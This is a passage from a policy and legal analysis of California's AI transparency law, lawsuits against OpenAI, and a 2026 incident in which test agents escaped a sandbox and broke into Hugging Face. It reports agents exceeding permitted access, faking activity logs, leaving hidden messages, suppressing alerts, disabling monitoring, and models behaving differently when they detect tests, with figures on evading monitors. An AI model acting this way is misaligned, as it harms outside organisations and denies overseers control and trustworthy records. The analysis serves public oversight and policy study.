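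The critique supports its pessimism with the 2008 financial crash and the failure of nutrition labels to end obesity. These examples are selective, since disclosure seems to have reduced injuries in mines and salt in rivers near fracking sites. Mining companies count injuries the same way, so investors can compare their records. But under SB 53, two developers can both report that their models fell below the threshold for dangerous biological knowledge even though they used different tests and thresholds. A legislator reading both reports would not learn which model was safer or where to set a common limit.

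By November 2026 California had begun moving towards conduct rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards and that independent testers examine models during training and before release. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. Two years earlier Newsom had vetoed a bill that required developers to be able to shut their models down.

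SB 53 probably did not supply much of the evidence for this move, although a defender of the law could say that the plan was to require disclosure first and set standards later. The governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. According to Pho, the state said that the intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Waiting for evidence also delays the standards. Moses points out that California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up, so standards adopted in 2027 would normally start in 2028.

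### Free speech and forced disclosure

American courts treat an order to publish information as a regulation of speech, so companies can raise a constitutional objection to disclosure rules. They can't raise the same objection to many rules about conduct, such as a requirement to guard model weights, because those rules don't make a developer say anything.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests a court might apply to a disclosure law. The most lenient, from the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision, lets the state require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial state interest and not unduly burdensome. Under the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no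 further than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

The first big test for AI concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled it to speak and to give up trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He found that it probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries help people compare products, but he applied the intermediate test and warned that xAI might still win. On November 18, the company asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him, and the court had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI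 companies to reveal their training data?*).

A broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. But according to Transformer, even the intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis for suing. Rashkovich worries that laws could stop and start unpredictably during such cases.

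SB 53's requirement to disclose risk assessments is probably more vulnerable to legal challenge than its requirement to publish a safety framework. When the Ninth Circuit blocked a law on social media reports in 2024, it suggested that a state could still make companies publish their existing moderation policies. A safety framework looks much more like such a policy than a risk assessment does. The same court also blocked a law that made online services report on their products' dangers to children. It objected that the law required businesses to give opinions, even though the reports were for officials and not the public. Courts have also struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

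Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask developers for facts rather than judgements. This is sensible legal advice, but it creates a problem for anyone trying to control a hidden risk. Legislators can safely require developers to disclose a model's release date and languages, but the public learns almost nothing about danger from them. The developer's judgement of how dangerous the model is would be much more useful, but a requirement to disclose it is also the easiest to challenge.

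A November 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling on climate reporting fits this pattern. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that California may require companies to disclose greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but for now may not require reports on indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk. A company can measure the fuel it burns but can only forecast its financial risk from climate change.

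### Secrets and unreleased models

Some information is dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen, for example, would help others design one. The California expert report recommended publishing general descriptions of risk but sending details of specific weaknesses first to those who can fix them. SB 53 lets developers remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general an express right to request the full version.

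Secrecy matters most for internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of its models, including unreleased ones. Employees may use an unreleased model for months to write code or do research, and the model may have access to the company's systems. The Assembly committee warned that the most serious risks may emerge well before release, but a transparency report is not due until release.

Under SB 53, large developers must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send the summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The law does not specify what an assessment must contain, and it does not require one before internal use begins. Either requirement would have to come from the developer's own framework.

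Few people will read these summaries, because they are exempt from public records requests and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The act expressly allows officials to pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but has no such provision for the summaries. The journalists, investors and campaigners who put pressure on polluters will therefore not see them. Officials with access to the summaries cannot order a developer to change anything.

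Business groups objected even to this, calling quarterly reports unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign governments might steal them. The concern about theft is reasonable, because a file describing the weaknesses of every leading developer's unreleased models would be valuable to both.

Several proposals would give officials more information without publishing it. Kolt and colleagues propose reporting to governments and independent experts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Charlotte Stix and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers adopt rules on who may use an unreleased model and for what, and share selected information about internal use with governments and other outsiders. California's November recommendations include transparency about how far AI systems are automating AI research.

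Developers could disclose some of the most useful facts without revealing a dangerous method. For example, they could report when employees started using a model, whether the model can alter the software that monitors it, and how much research it does without human review. These disclosures are closer to fact than to opinion, so requiring them should also be easier to defend in court than requiring a general assessment of catastrophic risk.

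## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the California lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps without waiting for instructions.) Hugging Face had no part in the test. SB 53 did not yet require a transparency report on one of the models involved, because OpenAI had not yet released it. Hugging Face therefore had no way of knowing about the risk.

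### How the intrusion came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and it switched off the filters that normally block such work so that it could see their full ability. It confined the models to a sandbox, a test environment without open access to the internet, but they got out. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

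The attack lasted four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems, according to *The Courtesy Regime* in the newsletter Harmonious Discourse. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part. The damage was small for an attack of this size. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

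Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on July 16. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. On July 21, OpenAI said that the agents had run on its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November.

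Reporting rules are based on the assumption that the firm knows about a danger and outsiders do not. In this case the victim, Hugging Face, knew first, and it had a skilled security team, which many organisations lack. No duty to report could have made OpenAI warn Hugging Face during the attack because, by its own account, OpenAI did not know the attack was happening.

OpenAI's first account left out a good deal. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report after its review but gave no date. OpenAI later published the report and let Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigate part of the incident.

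### Three intrusions in Anthropic's records

Harmonious Discourse recounts that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. Anthropic found three cases, the earliest from April, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. It published them on July 30.

Anthropic had told its models that their test environments were isolated, but an outside company that ran some of the tests had left the environments connected to the internet. One model stopped after it identified the system it had entered as real. Anthropic blamed faulty test arrangements and said that none of the models had deliberately tried to escape. That distinction is reasonable for a researcher studying what the models were trying to do, but it matters less to the organisations whose systems they entered.

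Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic had not been able to reach one of them by the time it published. Telling victims is useful because an organisation that learns of a break-in can change its passwords and find out what the intruder saw. Data breach laws already require this kind of notice when a firm loses personal information. But Anthropic's notice came only because it chose to look, and in the earliest case it came about three months late.

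Meta has since disclosed that its models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. When the law does not require reports, companies choose which failures to disclose. Harmonious Discourse argues that outsiders can then learn nothing from a developer's silence, because they cannot distinguish a developer with no incidents from one that has kept several quiet. Companies that disclose incidents also get bad publicity, though they may get some good publicity too, since a report that a model got around its developer's controls also advertises how capable it is.

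### Whether the law required a report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which it defines in four categories. Legislators in New York and Illinois copied this definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the four categories to the Hugging Face case and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

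| Type of incident | Harm required | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Far below this level |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
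| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

Three of the categories require actual serious harm. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but the third category makes loss of control reportable only if someone is injured, and stolen data does not count as bodily injury.

The fourth category requires deception, and in July Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence is stronger now. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Few things would deceive a developer more clearly than falsifying the records it uses to check on its models. The agents also escaped from the sandbox, which was one of OpenAI's controls. Harmonious Discourse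 objects that the models did not evade OpenAI's controls because OpenAI had switched them off, but OpenAI had switched off only the filters.

Press accounts disagree about whether the law exempts tests. KQED reports that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, while Harmonious Discourse finds no explicit exemption for safety evaluations. The statute's exclusion applies only to the fourth category, and only to deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". For example, a developer that designs a test to induce a model to disable its monitoring need not report that the model did so. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking inside a sandbox. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed it to make the agents deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

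The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that the intrusion caused little financial loss and no injuries, far short of mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage. One can reasonably argue that the requirement was still met, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision or evade their developer's control, and these agents did both. But the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of harm on that scale, and the agents were looking for test answers. The statute does not specify how large an increase in risk is "material", or what to compare it with.

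The developer has to answer these questions before it reports, which may take a long investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that the law should not require developers to have this information before they report, because incident reports are supposed to produce it. In the case of the faked logs, METR's findings came out in late August, but the 15-day deadline would have expired in early August, even counting from OpenAI's announcement.

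California officials decided that the law did not apply. At a hearing on August 10, before METR published its findings, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion.

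A report to the state might not have revealed much anyway. Arnold and Llerena say that existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. They list what officials would need to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether earlier incidents had given it any warning. The report would also have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, not the public. The public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary statement, which counts in favour of voluntary disclosure, though OpenAI made the statement after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

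### Reporting near misses

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI asked California on August 21 to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing.

In addition to a new duty to report, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Both would be conduct rules. A duty to report cannot solve the problem that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, but a monitoring rule would help.

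However, OpenAI's request covered only behaviour that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face intrusion, but not an agent that attacked only its developer's own systems. California alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own systems and gained administrator access to critical ones. An agent that can take over the computers its developer uses to control it may be a more serious warning than one that steals test answers.

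Critics suspected OpenAI's motives because it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford them. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused great cost and delay. But legislators could apply the monitoring duty only to large developers, as they did with SB 53's most extensive duties. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

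Arnold and Llerena want developers to report a wider range of events: those that are unexpected, reveal dangerous abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety and security. Losing control of a model would be reason enough to report, even if no one was hurt.

One reason to require reports of near misses is that injuries may be too rare to reveal a problem. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control had a 1-in-1,000 chance of injuring someone, there would be a 92% chance that 80 of them injured no one. Under a law that required reports only of injuries, officials would then probably receive none. Under a law that covered near misses, they would receive 80 and could look for common causes.

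American aviation has worked this way since 1976. Pilots and other aviation staff can send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. NASA has no power to punish airlines, so pilots have less to fear from reporting to it.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a pilot who nearly hits another plane usually knows it, while an AI developer may have to look for its near misses. Anthropic had to search 141,006 test runs to find three intrusions. A developer that searches less will find less to report, so a law that requires reporting near misses could discourage searching, just as the duty to report dangerous chemicals discourages testing. Arnold and Llerena recognise the same problem in risk assessments, so they want the law to set minimum requirements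 for those assessments.

Arnold and Llerena also want to limit the burden on developers. Developers could describe most near misses in periodic reports and give immediate notice only of the worst ones, adding details after they had dealt with the emergency. Officials would protect trade secrets and could allow companies to combine their reports anonymously. These protections should make developers more candid, but they would also keep the information from journalists and investors, so the reports would be useful mainly to officials who can act on them. Arnold and Llerena warn that information gives society little in return for its cost if it stays in a state agency with limited authority.

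### California's case against OpenAI

Prosecutors responded to the Hugging Face intrusion even though it did not trigger the reporting law. In August the attorneys general of 15 other states wrote to OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They said that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection laws and demanded that it stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. Drug companies must similarly show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but the attorneys general's letter does not have the force of a court order.

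California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation the same month. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. The title page of his complaint cites two older and much broader laws rather than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law lets the state act against conditions that endanger or interfere with the community. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

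Part of the case is a claim of deception. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. He says these statements were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. The claim would fail if the statements were true or if OpenAI had never made them.

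The other part concerns what OpenAI did. Bonta alleges that it tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in an environment with flaws that the agents could exploit. He argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. The allegation would be the same if OpenAI had told everyone exactly how it ran its tests. (The division between the two laws is less neat, since the Unfair Competition Law also covers unfair conduct.)

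Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also seeks repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A single penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but violations can add up. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, based on more than 240,000 violations. The court counted misleading communications, so a penalty of this kind depends on how widely a company spread a claim, not on how much harm it did to outsiders.

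OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. In the complaint, Bonta disputes that OpenAI has cooperated, saying that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

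The objection about being singled out has some merit, because an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Meta, which have reported intrusions of their own. If careful testing is slow and expensive, the order could give OpenAI's rivals an advantage. That is a reason to apply the same standard to every developer, but it does not show that OpenAI's testing was acceptable.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the attack. Arnold and Llerena found it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its agents to escape, while Bonta calls the attack entirely foreseeable. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that their work there had covered what would happen when models became good enough to cheat their way through the systems around them. That suggests that people at OpenAI had thought about this type of failure, but not that managers expected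 this particular attack.

Boone notes that Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing an early October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Disclosure deserves some credit here, since the published information helped a prosecutor who has the power to go to court. But lawyers may now advise other developers to publish less. Mandatory reports would remove that choice, which is one of the better arguments for requiring them.

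### Florida's suit over harm to users

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, before the Hugging Face intrusion, over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves, made teenagers dependent on it and gave dangerous advice, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. The suit also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the state's consumer protection law.

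In Florida's case, the deception claim is easier to connect to the harm. OpenAI said that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". Florida alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances of safety when deciding whether to use the product, and that teenagers who believed them and used it came to harm. If OpenAI had admitted the danger, some parents would presumably have kept their children away from ChatGPT. Hugging Face, by contrast, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and could not have refused, so an honest description of the sandbox would have given it little to act on.

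Besides deception, Florida's case includes counts for negligence, defective design and public nuisance, which do not require anyone to have believed an advertisement. In a count about children's personal data, the state also borrows the language of the unfairness test, arguing that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. Some of the alleged victims were never users. The state says that ChatGPT helped people who went on to commit mass shootings, and the people they shot had no more reason than Hugging Face to have relied on OpenAI's advertising.

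### Harm to people who relied on nothing

Deception law can help a bystander, but only indirectly. A private person who sues under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice and, if the claim is for deception, must normally have relied on the false statement. The attorney general does not have to prove loss or reliance. He only has to show that the statement was likely to mislead members of the public, so he can bring the case even if nobody at Hugging Face had read OpenAI's assurances.

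Even if the plaintiff wins and the court orders OpenAI to stop making the false claim, OpenAI could comply either by making its testing as careful as it had promised or by deleting the promise. Only the first would make Hugging Face safer. Hugging Face also might not recover its costs, because repayment under this law normally means returning money that the defendant took from someone, and Hugging Face's losses came from dealing with the attack.

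Reliance by others may also have harmed outsiders indirectly. Customers who trusted OpenAI's sandboxes may have given it business that paid for more testing, and legislators who trusted them may have seen less need for safety standards. If honest statements had made either group more demanding, outsiders would have been safer. This is plausible but would be very hard to prove, and it depends on customers or legislators acting on behalf of companies like Hugging Face.

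Public nuisance law offers bystanders more direct protection. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for indoor use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The children at risk decades later had never seen the advertisements. The companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million, mainly to deal with the paint. But even this case depended partly on what the companies had said, because the court limited their responsibility to homes built before 1951 after finding too little evidence that they had promoted the paint for indoor use after that.

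Bonta may find it harder to show that OpenAI's tests created a public nuisance. California law requires a nuisance to affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. Lead paint was already on the walls of many homes, whereas the best-known victim of OpenAI's agents is a single company that suffered limited damage. Bonta argues that the danger continues and could reach anyone who depends on a computer or an internet connection. He points to other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including some on foreign government databases that hold health information. A judge would have to decide whether such a widespread risk counts as a nuisance when most of the people exposed to it have not yet been harmed.

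### Whether deception law rewards smaller promises

Deception law has the same weakness as SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, because a vague promise is hard to break. Suppose two developers run the same dangerous test in equally badly built sandboxes, but only one has told the public that it monitors its agents constantly. If agents escape from both, the developer that made the claim has a deception case to answer and the other probably does not.

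Developers were weakening their safety promises before California sued. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if they came close to certain danger levels. Fear of deception claims was probably not a major reason, since competition is a simpler explanation. But a large penalty for broken promises would give developers another reason to promise less.

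Two things limit this effect. Large developers cannot avoid the subject, because SB 53 requires them to publish a framework. Customers also want assurances. A bank or hospital may ask a potential AI supplier how it controls its models, and the supplier could lose the sale if it refuses to answer. This pressure is weaker for private tests than for released products, because customers have less reason to ask about a model that only the developer's staff can reach.

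The nuisance claim avoids this defect because a developer gains nothing under it by promising less. Both developers in the example would have to defend how they ran the test. But neither could have looked up in advance what California required, because the state has no standard for how secure a sandbox must be or how closely a developer must watch its agents. A judge would have to decide both questions from expert evidence after the agents had escaped.

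## Whether developers' safety reports can be checked

In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misbehaving model would cause a catastrophe, from "very low" to "low". The change appeared in its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on how the company tested the model and what it found. Anthropic made the change after learning that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, in some cases months earlier. Its previous estimate may have been honest, but it was based on what the company knew at the time.

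A developer must be able to measure a risk to report it truthfully, and readers can't rely on the report unless someone else can check it.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers mostly learn how a model behaves by putting it in invented situations. A tester might give it a coding task with an easy way to cheat and count how often it cheats. That count can be a poor guide to ordinary use if the model recognizes that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness.

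Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it recognises as tests and in 20% of those it takes to be real. The developer then trains a new version that has the same tendencies but detects tests more reliably.

| Results of 1,000 test runs | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that the model recognises as tests | 900 | 990 |
| Misbehaviour in those runs | 9 | about 10 |
| Misbehaviour in the other runs | 20 | 2 |
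| Rate the developer reports | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Rate in real use | 20% | 20% |

The developer would truthfully report that misbehaviour had fallen by more than half, although the new version is no safer to use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one test. A model that considers this in nearly every run has many chances to judge correctly, though considering the possibility does not mean concluding that it is being evaluated.

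Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

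Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during its behavioural tests, looking for suspicion that the model did not voice. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

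A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better in order to pass, or worse because it believes that nobody real can get hurt. Anthropic had told the models that broke into other organisations' systems that they were in a simulation. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, presented evidence that awareness of a test improves behaviour in a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. He reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it.

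Anthropic wrote of an earlier model, Sonnet 5, that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly. Awareness is also unlikely to explain the whole fall from 39% to 3.1%, because Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the same sandbox test while showing less sign of it. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes. Awareness can be hard to detect from outside. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by AISI, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

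More realistic tests would help. Evaluators have built coding tests that several 2025 models could not reliably distinguish from real work, though such tests need regular updates as models improve.

### Watching models at work

Developers can also monitor a model in use, typically by having a second model read its actions and written reasoning. This doesn't require them to invent a convincing situation. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

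凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes, without writing down its working. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot detect a plan that the model never writes down.

In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it got out of the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, or in about one run in six overall. Earlier models had succeeded in less than 15% of their attempts. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers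 monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### What companies choose to publish

A developer can also leave out what it does know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a study run from Stanford, measures how much AI companies publish about their main models. It gives a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses, on subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use the model after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

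The fall partly reflects changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made the criteria for several items stricter and scored some companies, including xAI and Alibaba, for the first time. A company could therefore have published the same amount as in 2024 and lost points. The new companies do not explain Meta's fall from 60 to 31, though the stricter criteria might explain some of it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much the company chooses to prioritise it, since the industry as a whole has no strong incentive either way.

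The wide gap between IBM and the lowest scorers supports that conclusion, and therefore the case for a legal duty to publish. SB 53 came into force just after this edition, so the scores describe mostly voluntary disclosure. They also measure only whether a company published something, so a developer that published the results of a badly designed safety test would score higher than one that ran a good test and kept the results private.

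The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closer to judging conduct. Independent experts grade companies' safety practices using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Because the grades depend on judgement, they are harder to reproduce than a count of disclosures. The institute's finding that four leading developers had weakened or dropped commitments to pause is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old commitments with the new ones.

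### Frameworks that their authors can rewrite

Those weakened commitments affect what an audit can show because SB 53 holds a large developer to its current framework. Suppose a developer promised in 2024 to pause if a model reached a certain level of hacking ability, then removed the promise in 2026. If a model reached that level in 2027 and the developer did not pause, an auditor would correctly report that the developer had complied with its framework.

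EPA sets the limit on lead in drinking water, publishes it as a number, and applies it to every supplier, so a supplier whose sample exceeds the limit cannot raise the limit to pass. A safety standard for AI would likewise have to come from someone other than the developer, apply equally to the developer's rivals, and specify in advance which test results count as failures.

Developers often do not specify what result would cross their own safety thresholds. In one test of Mythos 5.2, teams including biology experts used the model to work on a difficult research problem. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable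 and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that judgement but asks what higher number would have changed it. He disagrees with Anthropic's decision on its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Outsiders can dispute such decisions, but they cannot show that a developer has broken a rule if nobody has said what would break it.

Thresholds can go out of date, so developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks, just as regulators revise legal standards. Anthropic's August report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and a changed threshold is not necessarily looser. But a developer can change its thresholds without outside approval, whereas a water company that wants a different limit has to persuade EPA to change it, usually in public.

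### What happened to nutrition labels

Advocates of greater disclosure by AI companies often cite nutrition labels as a model. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that the comparison undermines their case. The paper covers training-data laws, such as California's AB 2013, but the three gaps it identifies also apply to safety reports.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law aims to achieve and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose only whether their data include copyrighted material, as almost any large collection of text does. A novelist therefore cannot learn from the disclosure whether a developer trained a model on her book. SB 53 has a similar gap. It requires large developers to summarise the results of their risk assessments but not to report how often the model recognised the tests, so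 a reader cannot tell how much to trust the results.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires of companies and what anyone makes them do. When the FDA took random samples of food in 1994, it found that 48% of labels misstated vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped using random samples to check labels, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

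Private lawsuits did not make up for this. American consumers cannot sue under the federal labelling laws, though a competitor can sue over misleading claims. Shen and colleagues' example is POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company that they say successfully sued Coca-Cola over a juice containing very little pomegranate. The Supreme Court let POM's case go ahead in 2014, but a jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016, so the example is weaker than they suggest.

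Food labels are easier to check than AI developers' disclosures. A chemist can measure the vitamins in a tin of food without the manufacturer's help, but nobody can work out everything a model was trained on from its answers. Government agencies also employ far fewer AI specialists than food scientists. Developers may have a reason to disclose little, because admitting they used copyrighted books could lead to a lawsuit that costs much more than the fine for an incomplete disclosure.

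The impact gap arises when disclosure is accurate and enforced but doesn't improve what companies do. From 2023, American food companies had to list sesame as an allergen. Some bakeries found it difficult to keep every trace of sesame out of their bread, so they added sesame and put it on the label. The labels were accurate, but people with a sesame allergy had less bread to choose from. A developer could respond to a safety law in the same way, by warning that every model may be dangerous in every respect. An attorney general would not find that warning false, but readers could not use it to tell one model from another.

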